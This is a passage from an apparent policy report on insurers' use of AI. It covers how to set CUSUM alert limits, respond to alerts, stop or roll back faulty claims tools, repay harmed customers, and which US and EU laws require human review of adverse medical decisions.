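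Hospitals provide closer parallels to insurance. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, applied the method to a maternity unit's records of newborns in poor condition. For first-time mothers, raising the alert limit from 1 to 1.5 lengthened the average gap between false alarms from 1,730 births to 4,420, but it also lengthened the average time to detect a real increase from 710 births to 1,300. They preferred the lower limit because missing a deterioration in care is worse than investigating unnecessarily.

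Raising the limit can prevent many false alarms while missing few additional changes. *KAISEN* (2026) tested CUSUM alerts on models that predict patients' risk of disease, in 48 simulated runs that each contained a change. Doubling the limit cut false alarms from 59 to 11 and detections only from 41 to 38, though the average delay before detection roughly doubled. An insurer should therefore try several limits on its own past data before choosing one.

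### Why alerts can mislead

All these calculations depend on knowing the normal error rate. If the true rate has always been 5% but the insurer believes it is 4%, a CUSUM with a limit of 4.7 gives a false alarm about every 43 working days instead of every 135. An estimate from 1,000 audited denials can easily be a percentage point off, so the insurer should audit several thousand before relying on a precise limit, and treat alerts before then as provisional.

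Watching more measures also increases the number of false alarms. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) raises this problem for models with many inputs. If 50 independent measures each had the same false alarm rate as the daily check above, there would be at least one false alarm on 31% of days. It's better to set strict limits on a few measures that reflect harm to customers and use the rest to find causes.

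The mix of cases can change too. Suppose the normal error rate is 2% for simple claims and 10% for complex ones. If complex claims grow from a quarter of denials to half, the overall rate rises from 4% to 6%, even though the tool is no worse at either kind. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* (Cordier, Prieur and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same problem among surgeons, some of whom operate on sicker patients, by comparing each surgeon's results with the expected risk of each operation. An insurer can likewise compare the tool's errors with the rate expected for each type of claim. It should still ask whether a 10% error rate on complex claims is acceptable, because the adjustment treats that rate as normal.

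Cordier and colleagues also plotted how many more bad outcomes occurred than expected, because surgeons found the CUSUM score hard to interpret. Insurance managers would probably find "seven more wrongful denials than expected" more useful than "a score of 4.9".

### Weighing delay against false alarms

The insurer can compare two limits by estimating what each would cost in a year:

yearly cost = (false alarms × cost of investigating one) + (real faults × days of delay × harm per day)

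In the example, the insurer finds the fault about 11 days sooner with a CUSUM limit of 4.7 than with a limit of 9.7, which spares about 90 people a wrongful denial. If a false alarm takes 5 staff days to investigate, the lower limit requires about 9 staff days a year. Even if such a fault occurs only once every two years, that work protects an average of about 45 people a year and is clearly worthwhile. If each investigation took 100 staff days, the lower limit would require about 185 staff days a year, and the insurer would do better to find a way to confirm alerts that takes less staff time.

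The least certain input to this calculation is the number of real faults, which most insurers can only guess. Japan's General Insurance Association told the IAIS that too few AI incidents had accumulated to learn from, and asked supervisors to collect cases and share them quickly. Until supervisors do so, an insurer can calculate how rare faults would have to be to justify the higher limit, then judge whether they are likely to be that rare.

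The harm per day varies more between systems than the other figures do. The IAIS gives the example of accepting fewer errors where they directly affect policyholders. An insurer can therefore set a higher alert limit for premium errors, which it can refund, than for wrongly denied surgery.

An insurer can also set two limits on the same score. When the score reaches 4.7, someone investigates, and when it reaches 9.7, the tool stops denying claims until a manager decides otherwise. At the normal error rate, the score would reach the second limit by chance only about once in 24 years.

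### A sample schedule

The schedule below is one reasonable starting point, but no supervisor prescribes it. The document search tool and the two high-risk systems come from the earlier risk ratings. The medium-risk example is a chatbot that answers customers' questions about their cover.

| Check | Low risk (document search) | Medium risk (chatbot) | High risk (medical claims tool, motor pricing model) |
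|---|---|---|---|
| Automated checks for missing data and changed answers on fixed test cases | Monthly | Daily | Daily |
| Automated comparison of outputs by group, such as type of treatment | None | Weekly | Daily |
| Staff audit of randomly chosen outputs | 50 a year | 50 a week | 20 a working day, with a CUSUM |
| Complaints, appeals and overrides | Yearly | Monthly | Weekly |
| Final outcomes and fairness measures | None | Every six months | Quarterly |
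| Full reassessment | Every two years | Yearly | Every six months |

If the insurer audits 50 searches a year and all are correct, it can rule out only an error rate above about 6%. That is good enough for a tool whose mistakes staff can usually see. The medical claims tool recommends only about 12 denials a working day, so clinicians can audit all of them. For the pricing model, actuaries would compare predicted claims with actual claims instead of using a staff audit.

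Some events require an immediate check, even if none is scheduled. After a model update, the insurer should rerun its test cases and start a new CUSUM, because a low score carried over from the old version could hide the new version's first errors. Extra audits are worth paying for in the first two weeks, when a fault in the update will start doing harm.

A new product has no established error rate, and the model may have been trained on data from quite different customers. A motor insurer that starts covering electric scooters, for example, has no past scooter claims to compare with. Staff should review every adverse decision at first and move to sampling once they have enough results to set an alert limit.

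A catastrophe changes the number and kind of claims overnight. A fraud model may have learned that a dozen similar claims from one street suggest an organised scheme, but an insurer should expect such claims after a hailstorm. The claims manager should be able to relax or switch off that rule on the day of the storm, without waiting for data to show that it is delaying payments.

Complaints need their own limit. If a tool normally attracts 10 complaints a month, chance alone will produce 20 or more only about once in 290 months. But five complaints that describe the same mistake deserve an investigation even if the total looks normal.

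### Responding to an alert

An alert is useful only if someone has the authority to act on it. The IAIS suggests a detailed responsibility matrix for each stage of a system's life, and this matrix should cover the response to alerts. The matrix below is for a high-risk claims tool. Its deadlines are illustrative and run from the alert unless stated otherwise.

| Step | Who may order it | How fast |
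|---|---|---|
| Confirm the alert | Monitoring analyst | Same working day |
| Limit the system | Claims manager on duty | Same working day |
| Send affected cases to staff | Claims manager on duty | Same working day |
| Find the cause | Manager responsible for the system, with a clinician and the vendor | First findings in three working days |
| Return to the previous version | Manager responsible for the system | One working day after finding that an update is to blame |
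| Retrain, revalidate and restart | Independent validation team approves the restart | No deadline |
| Reopen past decisions | Named senior executive | Urgent cases in two working days, the full plan in ten |
| Compensate customers | Same executive | Within 30 days of finding each error |
| Tell the supervisor | Head of compliance | By the legal deadline, or once harm to customers is likely |

A fairly junior manager can limit the system, but only an independent team can approve its return to normal use, because a hasty restart can repeat the harm, whereas an unnecessary pause means a few days of extra work. The claims manager also needs a written assurance that pausing the system in good faith won't count against them, especially if their bonus depends on processing claims quickly.

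**Confirming the alert.** Sibanda and Sibanda say that every investigation should start by checking that the data is accurate. Suppose the CUSUM has passed 4.7 because clinicians found 8 wrongful denials among the last 55. A second clinician rereads those 8 files and considers 3 of the denials correct, which lowers the score to about 1.8. The lower score doesn't yet rule out a problem, because rereading just the denials marked as wrong can only reduce it. The second clinician should also reread some denials that the first one passed, without knowing the original verdicts.

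A fresh sample gives stronger evidence. Suppose the clinicians audit another 200 denials and treat the alert as confirmed if 12 or more were wrongful. If the wrongful denial rate has doubled from 4% to 8%, they will confirm the alert about 88% of the time. If the rate is still 4%, they will wrongly confirm it about 11% of the time.

**Limiting the system.** A tool that denies treatment shouldn't keep doing so while engineers look for the fault. The insurer can often restrict part of the tool and keep the rest running. For example, it might let the tool approve claims but not deny them, or stop it from handling physiotherapy claims. If clinicians review all 200 daily denials at 15 minutes each, the work takes 50 hours a day, or about eight people working seven hours each.

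To find the cause, investigators should compare the date of the change with the dates of updates, new data sources and new instructions to staff, and then break the errors down by type of claim. Cordier and colleagues estimate the start of a deterioration as the last time the score stood at zero. Because this is only an estimate, if a vendor's update came a week earlier, it is more cautious to use the date of the update. The IAIS also suggests sharing important findings with the vendor, which may know whether other insurers have the same problem.

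Rolling back to the previous version of a model fixes a fault caused by an update, provided that the insurer kept that version and it still accepts current data. It doesn't help when the fault comes from a change in outside conditions. If repair costs have risen, for example, last year's pricing model will be at least as wrong as this year's.

Before retraining, staff must correct the records of wrongful denials, or the new model will learn to make the same errors. The validation team can then run the retrained tool alongside the staff, without letting it decide anything, and audit 400 of the denials it recommends. If the tool passes only when at most 20 of those denials are wrongful, it has about a 1% chance of passing if its error rate is still 8%, and about an 87% chance if the rate is back to 4%.

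### Kill switches and going back to manual work

Industry groups disagreed about the IAIS's proposal for kill switches, which stop a system under preset conditions. The IIF objected that kill switches and backup systems "may be impracticable, inefficient and unnecessary", depending on the system and its importance to the business, and that regulators shouldn't write particular technical fixes into their expectations. Japan's General Insurance Association accepted kill switches and proposed adding mechanical controls on a system's inputs and outputs.

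The final IAIS paper adopted most of the Japanese wording and says insurers should "examine, where applicable, the necessity of" these measures. An insurer can therefore conclude that a document search doesn't need a kill switch, so the text already meets much of the IIF's concern. The IIF's objection is weakest for tools that deny claims or make payments by themselves, because an insurer with no practical way to stop such a tool has good reason not to let it act alone.

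The IIF does have a point about systems that a business can't run without. If a motor insurer's pricing model stops, the insurer can't sell or renew policies, and some customers could be left without cover that the law requires. Stopping the model therefore has to mean switching to something else, such as the last approved price list. The IAIS similarly recommends that, in new or unexpected conditions, a system whose confidence is too low should "fail safely or escalate to human intervention". The insurer has to define "safely" for each system. For a claims tool, it means sending the cases it can't process to staff, because denying them all would be dangerous.

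The conditions for stopping the tool should also be stricter than those for starting an investigation. If the daily check of 20 denials triggered an automatic shutdown, it would stop a properly working tool about twice a year. Some stopping conditions need no statistics, such as a payment above the policy's maximum or an attempt by an AI agent to use an account it has no permission to access.

An insurer has to know how many people it would need to take over the tool's work in a shutdown. If the tool handles 2,000 claims a day and a person needs 10 minutes for each, a full shutdown would require about 48 people working seven hours a day. With only 20 people, the insurer would settle 840 claims a day and have a backlog of 5,800 after a five-day week. The shutdown itself would then keep patients waiting. Often the staff can cope only with a partial stop, in which the tool keeps approving simple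 claims.

Those people also need current written rules, access to the original files and recent practice. An employee who has spent three years approving a tool's suggestions may be slow to assess a claim from scratch. An insurer can test the team's readiness inexpensively by switching the tool off for a morning every quarter and checking how many claims the team completes and how many it gets right.

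### Reopening past decisions

Repairing the tool doesn't help the people it has already harmed. Suppose the insurer in the example limits its tool 14 working days after the fault began. By then the tool has made 2,800 denials, and at an 8% error rate about 224 of them are wrong. About 112 of those errors would have happened without the fault. The insurer can't easily tell which errors the fault caused and has no good reason to try, because it owes all 224 people their money.

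Rereading 2,800 files at 15 minutes each takes 700 hours, or 100 working days for one clinician. The insurer should start with patients who are still waiting for treatment and can narrow the search if the fault affected only one type of claim. It shouldn't limit the review to people who complained. To check the starting date, clinicians can audit a sample of denials from the weeks before it and go further back if that sample also contains too many errors.

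Well-documented examples come from insurance pricing in Australia and Britain. The companies and regulators involved did not blame AI, but finding and repaying customers would have taken much the same work if AI had been at fault. *When the price is not right* (2023) describes how 11 Australian insurers reviewed whether they had given customers the discounts they promised. The report is by the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which supervises how insurers treat customers. The insurers had overcharged more than 5.6 million customers and had to repay an estimated A\$815 million, including interest.

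That is about A\$145 per customer, often spread over several years, and few people would spot it on a renewal notice. One of the insurers, Insurance Australia Limited, misled over 600,000 customers between March 2014 and September 2019, according to Bright Law's *ASIC Report on insurance pricing promises*. A court fined it A\$40 million. Regularly comparing the discounts promised with the premiums charged could have caught such errors years earlier, and ASIC now expects insurers to test policy-level pricing data this way.

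ASIC publicly warned insurers of the risk in 2013, 2015 and 2017, but ordered the reviews only in late 2021. Its deputy chair said that earlier action "would have avoided much of the consumer harm", according to ifa's *Regulator slams insurers for failing to address pricing failures*. She also blamed complicated pricing and underinvestment in systems, controls and data. An alert limit alone would not have solved the problem, because these insurers already had reason to investigate and did not do so thoroughly enough.

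Poor records then slowed the reviews. Some insurers had no central list of the discounts they had promised, so staff had to search old brochures, websites and letters. The 11 companies examined more than 300,000 documents and 30,000 phone calls. An insurer that has not kept old versions of an AI model and its inputs would have similar trouble working out which customers a fault affected.

In the British case, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) banned home and motor insurers, from January 2022, from charging existing customers more at renewal than equivalent new customers. Direct Line miscalculated the new-customer price for some people and overcharged them. In September 2023 it estimated that it would repay about £30 million, according to The Irish News' *Direct Line to pay out 30m to overcharged home and car insurance* (2023). It agreed with the regulator to review past policies and contact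 the affected customers itself, as the FCA's *Direct Line to carry out a past business review* explains, so nobody had to complain to be repaid.

Compensation should restore what the customer lost, which may be more than the amount the insurer kept. A refund with interest is usually enough for an overcharged premium. If the insurer wrongly denied a medical claim, it may also owe the cost of a loan the patient took out to pay for treatment.

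The insurer should tell its supervisor about a problem before it has finished counting the people affected. Reporting deadlines and thresholds vary between jurisdictions. In Australia, insurers must report actual and likely significant breaches of the law. An early report can be short, stating what went wrong, roughly how many people it may affect and what the insurer has done to stop it. ASIC made a senior executive at each company responsible for the review. That executive had to confirm in writing that the review was satisfactory, and confirm again once the company had fixed the faults, repaid the customers and reported the breaches.

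## Which decisions a human should make or review

A reviewer who reads a case before the decision takes effect can prevent harm that an alert would reveal only later. But reviewers' time is expensive, so an insurer has to choose which cases they see. The law now requires human review for some medical decisions.

### Four possible rules

The health insurer in the earlier example uses a tool that denies 200 of 2,000 claims a day. Suppose 150 of the denials are simple and 2% of those are wrong, while the other 50 are complex and 10% of those are wrong. That makes 3 + 5 = 8 wrong denials a day. Patients contest 4 denials a day, of which 2 are wrong. Deciding a claim from scratch takes 10 minutes, and reviewing a denial takes 15.

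| Rule | Files read per day | Staff hours per day | Wrong denials that a person reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides every case | 2,000 | about 330 | 8 of 8 |
| A person reviews every denial | 200 | 50 | 8 of 8 |
| A person reviews only complex denials | 50 | 12.5 | 5 of 8 |
| A person reviews only contested denials | 4 | 1 | 2 of 8, after the denial |

Having a person decide every case also protects the insurer against wrong approvals. But it takes about 48 staff and delays the 1,800 claims that the tool would have paid immediately. The approach makes sense for a new product with no known error rate, or for rare and serious decisions such as cancelling a policy for fraud.

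Reviewing every adverse decision keeps approvals fast and puts staff time into the errors that hurt customers most. Health insurers already worked this way before AI. In NCOIL's *Financial Services & Multi-Lines Issues Committee Draft Minutes* (2025), J.P. Wieske of the American InsurTech Council, a trade group, said that a nurse could approve a treatment but only a doctor could refuse it. It is harder to decide what counts as adverse. A denied operation clearly does, but if a motor insurer counted every above-average premium, staff would have to review about half of all premiums.

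Reviewing only uncertain or high-value cases is cheaper still, but the insurer must be able to identify the uncertain ones. A tool can report high confidence in a wrong decision, especially on a kind of claim that is rare in its data. The insurer may also define "high-value" by cost to the company, which could exclude a \$300 denial that stops a poor patient from filling a prescription.

Reviewing only contested cases costs the least but protects the fewest people. According to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025), Josh Becker, the California senator behind the state's law on AI in medical decisions, cited data showing that American health insurers denied more than 49 million claims in 2021 and customers appealed fewer than 0.2% of them. Appeals are more common in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans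 choose over traditional Medicare. Carroll (2025), presenting the physicians' case to state legislators, cited a study in which patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of refused prior authorizations and won 81.7% of those appeals. Even if people appeal mainly the stronger cases, that success rate makes it hard to believe that all the other refusals were right.

### What the law requires

American states have mostly chosen human review of adverse decisions, but only for medical care. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) set the pattern for the Texas Legislature's *S.B. 815* (2025) and the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025). KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes the rules for Medicare. The National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), an association of state lawmakers, has drafted a broader text for states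 to copy, the *Model Act Regarding Insurers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act apply to insurers as well as other companies.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Decisions covered | Who must decide or review |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | In force since January 2025 | Denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity | A licensed clinician competent in the clinical issues |
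| Texas SB 815 | In force, applying from January 2026 | Findings that care is not medically necessary or appropriate | A person, because an automated system may not decide |
| Arizona HB 2175 | In force since July 2026 | Medical-necessity denials of claims and prior authorizations | The insurer's medical director |
| Maryland HB 820 | In force since October 2025 | Reviews of whether care is necessary | A health care provider, whom software may not replace |
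| Medicare Advantage rules | In force since 2024 | Medical-necessity denials | A health care professional |
| Medicare's WISeR trial | Began in six states in January 2026 | Prior authorization for selected services in traditional Medicare | A licensed clinician, for refusals |
| NCOIL model act | Draft with no legal force | Denial of all or part of any claim, in every line of insurance | Anyone with legal authority to deny the claim |
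| GDPR, Article 22 | In force since 2018 | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects | Someone at the company, if the customer asks |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding law whose duties have not yet started | Pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance | Trained people who oversee the system, though not every decision |

California's law requires the clinician to consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. When an insurer refuses care, it must give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. This is useful because the doctor can ask that person why, for example, the patient's last scan didn't count. An insurer can still reasonably let software approve requests. The law reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for clinicians, but that phrase refers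 back to a rule that restricts only denials and changes.

Since June 2026, Maryland health insurers have had to report each quarter how many adverse decisions they made, for which services, and whether they used AI or other software in making them, according to Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026), in *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*. The state's insurance commissioner can investigate a significant increase in adverse decisions, particularly in denials of emergency care.

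Several other states passed laws on AI in health insurance in 2026. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) lists their starting dates: June 2026 for Washington, July for Iowa, October for Alabama, and 1 January 2027 for Colorado, Georgia and Utah. Washington and Iowa forbid insurers to deny or delay care based on AI alone, and both require a qualified professional to make the final refusal. Alabama also requires a yearly certification that the insurer monitors its AI for accuracy.

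Indiana and Illinois have passed laws on downcoding, in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed. Since July 2026, Indiana has required a health professional to look at the medical record if AI would otherwise be the sole basis for the change. Illinois will require human review of every downcoding decision from 2028. Without these laws, an insurer that can't automatically deny a \$300 consultation might automatically pay \$120 for it.

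### Medicare, employers' plans and federal override

Federal rules bar Medicare Advantage insurers from using an algorithm that ignores a patient's individual circumstances to decide whether care is necessary. In 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, gave the example that a plan may use software to predict how long a patient will need nursing care but can't end payment based on that prediction alone. CMS had also proposed rules on bias and discrimination in these plans' use of AI, but KFF reports that the Trump administration did not finalise them.

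WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) brings AI to traditional Medicare, which has historically required little prior authorization. Technology companies review requests for selected services, such as some skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. They can use software to help approve a request, but only a licensed clinician can refuse one. CMS pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for quality. This incentive weakens the human safeguard, because the clinician works for a company that can earn more by refusing requests. Independent audits of a random sample of refusals would help show whether the incentive affects decisions.

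State laws do not apply to many patients with private insurance. Large American employers often pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to administer the plan. The federal Employee Retirement Income Security Act generally exempts these plans, which cover most workers with employer insurance, from state insurance rules. Federal law entitles these workers to a "full and fair" review of their claims, but KFF notes that no guidance yet explains what this means when an AI tool is involved. Two colleagues with the same illness and the same insurer named on their cards could therefore have different rights.

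The federal government has also tried to override state AI laws. In 2025, Republicans in Congress failed to add a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to a budget law. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Department of Justice task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In a later AI framework, his administration asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state laws but leave general consumer protection in place. The framework is only a set of recommendations. *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform*, from the patient advocacy group National Health Law Program, points out that the executive order can't cancel state laws either. However, the threat of a lawsuit may discourage some states.

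State insurance laws have extra protection because, under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal law doesn't displace them unless it specifically relates to insurance. State legislators relied on this act in NCOIL's *Resolution Affirming U.S. State-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Insurance* (2026), which opposes federal limits on state AI rules. A general ban on state AI laws might therefore leave SB 1120 in force, but Congress could remove that protection by naming insurance in the ban.

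### When a person only follows the system's recommendation

If a tool marks a claim "deny" and a doctor signs the denial without opening the medical record, whether this breaks the law depends on how the law is worded. University of Minnesota law professor Daniel Schwarcz told KFF Health News that most of the state bills he had seen require a person to sign off on the AI's decision but don't specify what that means.

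An earlier version of Texas's bill barred insurers' review agents from using an automated system even to "suggest" or "recommend" a denial. The final text says only that the system may not "make, wholly or partly," such a decision. Removing those verbs suggests that the legislature meant to allow recommendations. But the law's definition of an automated system includes systems that only recommend, and if the doctor adopts a recommendation without reading the file, the system has arguably made part of the decision. A cautious insurer in Texas would have the doctor write down reasons that refer to the medical record.

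Arizona regulated the doctor instead of the software. A version that the state's House passed explicitly barred the use of AI to deny claims. But the law as enacted requires the medical director to exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' summary, *HB 2175*. A doctor who merely follows a score or a nurse's note breaks this rule, and an insurer can't avoid it by arguing that its software isn't AI.

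Laws that only forbid AI as the "sole basis" for a denial are easier to satisfy. If a doctor looks at a score and a one-line summary, the insurer can say the score was not the only basis, even if the same AI tool wrote the summary. Utah's wording is stronger because, from January, the reviewer's judgment must be separate from the AI's recommendation. Mondaq reports that under Georgia's law, AI may not "supersede the judgment" of the clinician involved, but this does little if the clinician never makes an independent judgment.

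NCOIL's draft has the most detailed procedure. The reviewer must analyse the facts and the policy independently of any system and check the accuracy of the system's output. The insurer records the reviewer's name, the time of the decision and the reasons for it. But the draft doesn't require the reviewer to have medical training, so a claims adjuster with authority to deny claims could be the reviewer even when the dispute is about chemotherapy.

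In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a woman's score, and a lender refused her a loan after receiving it. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score. Accepting that argument would have left a gap in the law, because the agency would say that it decided nothing and the lender couldn't explain how the agency had calculated the score.

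The same reasoning could apply to a vendor that sells fraud or risk scores to insurers. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal. If an insurer's underwriters refuse 98 of every 100 applicants whom a vendor scores as high-risk, the vendor should expect Article 22 to cover its scores. The judgment concerned a score from another company, but European data protection authorities had already advised that a token human review doesn't take a company's own decisions outside Article 22. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result.

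Article 22 still allows an automated decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the customer explicitly consents or if a national law permits it with safeguards. Automated decisions that use health data need explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest, which makes full automation harder in life and health insurance than in motor insurance. Germany's data protection act lets insurers approve claims automatically. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed clarifying that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

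Article 14 of the AI Act instead requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can control them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without sufficient checking. These requirements apply whether the system decides or only recommends. But in insurance, the article doesn't require a person to approve each decision, so a life insurer could comply with it and still refuse some applicants automatically, subject to the GDPR.

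### The dispute over one rule for all insurance

The NCOIL draft came from Florida. A 2025 bill in the Florida Senate would have required a "qualified human professional" to make every decision to deny a claim. After it failed, Hillary Cassel, a state representative and lawyer for policyholders, sponsored a new version. Insurance Journal's *Florida House Panel Passes Bill Requiring Human Touch on Claims Denials* (2025) reported that insurers would have had to identify the person who denied each claim. The bill also covered reduced payments and expressly allowed AI to help process claims. The House passed it on 5 March 2026, but it died in a Senate committee eight days later, according to the Florida Senate's *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026).

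NCOIL's version has moved slowly too. In April 2026, legislators were still working from the June 2025 draft. NCOIL's *30 Day Materials and General Schedule* (2026), the agenda for its July meeting, listed a presentation on AI by Allstate's chief actuary but no vote on the model act.

Four trade groups representing most of the American insurance industry opposed the draft in a joint letter (ACLI, AHIP, APCIA and NAMIC, 2025). They objected to a "one-size-fits-all approach" and argued that existing law already holds insurers to the same standards whatever tool they use. They asked legislators to identify, before regulating AI itself, a risk in a particular line of insurance that no current law covers.

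At NCOIL's November 2025 meeting, Wieske gave examples of the effects of applying one rule to different products. Software already settles more than 90% of claims in many parts of health insurance. It rejects duplicates of invoices the insurer has already paid, and claims above the policy's maximum. The draft defines an algorithm broadly enough to include these checks, so a person would have to analyse each rejected duplicate. Wieske expected this to add cost without much value for customers, and he is probably right about such cases. The state medical laws largely avoid the problem by covering only judgments about medical necessity, and NCOIL could similarly exempt purely arithmetical denials.

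That exemption would need limits. Software can mistake two treatments on the same day for duplicates, or miscount what a patient has already claimed. An insurer should still audit a sample of these rejections and let customers ask for a human review.

Matt Overturf of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies argued that existing law is enough. He said that anything illegal for a human to do is also illegal with AI, and that regulators can already examine how an insurer treats its customers. Matt Lehman, an Indiana legislator, replied with the example of an insurance agent who was stopped halfway through a home quote. The underwriter told the agent that "AI and other factors" had ruled it out. Overturf answered that the software had only applied the insurer's underwriting rules sooner than a person would have.

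Overturf's answer would be enough if the software always applied the rules correctly, but neither the agent nor the homeowner could check that without an explanation. Existing law forbids many bad outcomes, but enforcing it often depends on someone noticing them. Wieske estimated that a state insurance department receives roughly 11,000 complaints a year, while American health insurers process about three billion claims. He wanted a law requiring insurers to govern and test their AI, partly because a reviewer who just confirms the system's output protects nobody. That is a good reason to add testing, but it doesn't show that medical denials don't need a doctor's review.

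The trade groups also called a model law premature because AI is changing quickly. Peter Kochenburger, a consumer representative at the NAIC, answered that one could make this argument about AI indefinitely (Hilton, 2025, *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers*). Among the regulators, Colorado's insurance commissioner wanted to move ahead with binding rules, while Iowa's preferred to learn more from examining insurers first.

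Doctors and patient groups focus on medical care. In Carroll's presentation, 61% of physicians said they worried that AI was increasing or would increase prior authorization denials. In the same presentation, 26% of patients who had experienced a denied claim reported significant delays in treatment, and 24% reported a decline in their health. Dave Almeida of the charity Blood Cancer United told NCOIL that AI could speed up approvals, and asked for particular attention to prior authorization so that patients don't face new obstacles.

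Miranda Motter of AHIP, the health insurers' association, told the legislators that health insurers do not use AI to deny prior authorization when there are clinical issues. The NAIC survey had found that 12% of insurers in the individual market were using, planning to use or exploring AI to review requests for denial. Both statements can be true if the software recommends denials and clinicians make the decisions, but the outcome then depends on how the clinicians treat the recommendation.

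Human review can also slow payment, though it doesn't have to delay every claim. If the insurer pays the 1,800 claims the tool approves and sends only the 200 proposed denials to staff, most customers wait no longer than before. A deadline can limit the wait for the rest. California's insurers generally have five business days to decide whether to approve care in advance, and at most 72 hours when the patient faces a serious and imminent threat. If an insurer can't review its denials in time, it should hire more reviewers or approve more claims automatically.

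### Calculating which denials to review

Where the law leaves a choice, an insurer can compare the benefit of a review with its cost. Reviewing a denial is worthwhile when

chance of error × catch rate × harm > cost of review

The catch rate is the share of wrong denials that a reviewer notices and corrects. Suppose a review costs \$40, a wrong denial does \$2,000 of harm and reviewers catch 60% of wrong denials. The threshold is then

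\$40 / (0.60 × \$2,000) = 3.3%

In the example at the start of this section, complex denials have a 10% chance of error, so reviewing one prevents an average of 0.10 × 0.60 × \$2,000 = \$120 of harm. Simple denials have a 2% chance of error, so reviewing one prevents an average of \$24. The insurer should therefore send only the 50 complex denials to a person, which costs \$2,000 a day and prevents \$6,000 of harm. Reviewing the 150 simple ones as well would cost another \$6,000 but prevent only \$3,600 more harm.

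Reviewing only the complex denials gives a net benefit of \$4,000 a day, compared with \$1,600 from reviewing all 200. An insurer that looked only at averages would miss this, because the overall error rate of 4% is above the threshold and reviewing every denial prevents more harm than it costs (\$9,600 against \$8,000).

The threshold depends heavily on the harm. With the same \$40 review and 60% catch rate:

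| Mistake | Harm | Review if the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal premium slightly too high | \$50 | Never (the formula gives 133%) |
| Small invoice wrongly rejected as a duplicate | \$100 | 67% |
| Typical wrong denial | \$2,000 | 3.3% |
| Wrongly denied operation | \$40,000 | 0.17% |

Human review is thus a poor way to find small pricing errors, but for a major operation, almost any doubt justifies a review.

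The formula must use the harm to the customer. Suppose the insurer counted only its own losses, and each appeal against a wrong denial cost it \$40 in staff time. In the example, patients contest a quarter of the wrong denials, so the expected loss would be \$10 per wrong denial, and no review would seem worthwhile. A supervisor examining a routing rule should therefore first ask how the insurer arrived at the harm figure. Pain and a shorter life are difficult to price, but an insurer that leaves them out for that reason will set the threshold too high.

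Reviewers also reverse some correct denials. If they wrongly reverse 2% of them, at \$500 each, the threshold rises from 3.3% to about 4.1%. The catch rate matters more, because if reviewers catch only 20% of wrong denials, the threshold rises to 10% and even reviewing complex denials only breaks even. This seems to justify fewer reviews, but it is usually better to find out why reviewers miss so many wrong denials.

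The insurer should estimate the chance of error from audits of similar past denials, because the tool's own confidence may be badly calibrated. It must also keep reviewing a random sample of denials below the threshold. Otherwise it won't notice if the error rate for simple claims rises from 2% to 6%, and the rule will keep exempting those claims from review.

### Whether people are owed a human decision

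Under this routing rule, the tool wrongly denies three simple claims a day, and nobody reads them unless the patients complain. One can object that each of these patients was owed a human judgment, regardless of the calculation. The insurer skipped their files because the tool rarely makes mistakes about other people with similar claims. A person who denies care can also listen to the patient, notice that a rule doesn't fit the case, and answer for the denial afterwards.

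The objection that patients are owed a human judgment doesn't depend on how accurate AI is. Someone who holds this view would still want a doctor to decide even if the software made half as many errors. Becker was partly making a prediction about accuracy when he said that an algorithm "cannot fully understand a patient's unique medical history or needs," and better systems could prove it wrong. Article 22 of the GDPR is closer to the view that people are owed a human judgment, since it applies to accurate decisions as well as inaccurate ones.

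There are good replies to the claim that patients are owed human judgment. A patient may care more about getting the right answer than about who gives it, and Overturf argued that AI can make decisions more consistent and less subjective. Other customers also have to pay for human judgment. Reviewing the 150 simple denials would cost the example insurer about \$1.5 million over 250 working days. And a doctor who signs a decision without reading the file hasn't used their judgment on the patient's case.

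The objection is still convincing for decisions that require judgment about a person, such as whether treatment is necessary, whether a customer lied or whether to refuse someone life insurance. It is weak for a duplicate invoice. An insurer can reasonably have a qualified person make every adverse decision that requires such judgment, even where the formula recommends against using one, and use the formula for the rest. For the decisions people always make, the formula can still show where a specialist's second opinion is worth the cost.

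### The right to contest a decision and correct the data

If a rule leaves some adverse decisions to software, customers need a way to reach a person. George Lang, a senator from Ohio, suggested at NCOIL's meeting that insurers could let AI decide, tell the customer, and offer human review on request. This would cost much less than reviewing every denial. But few people appeal, so it works better alongside routine review of serious decisions than in place of it.

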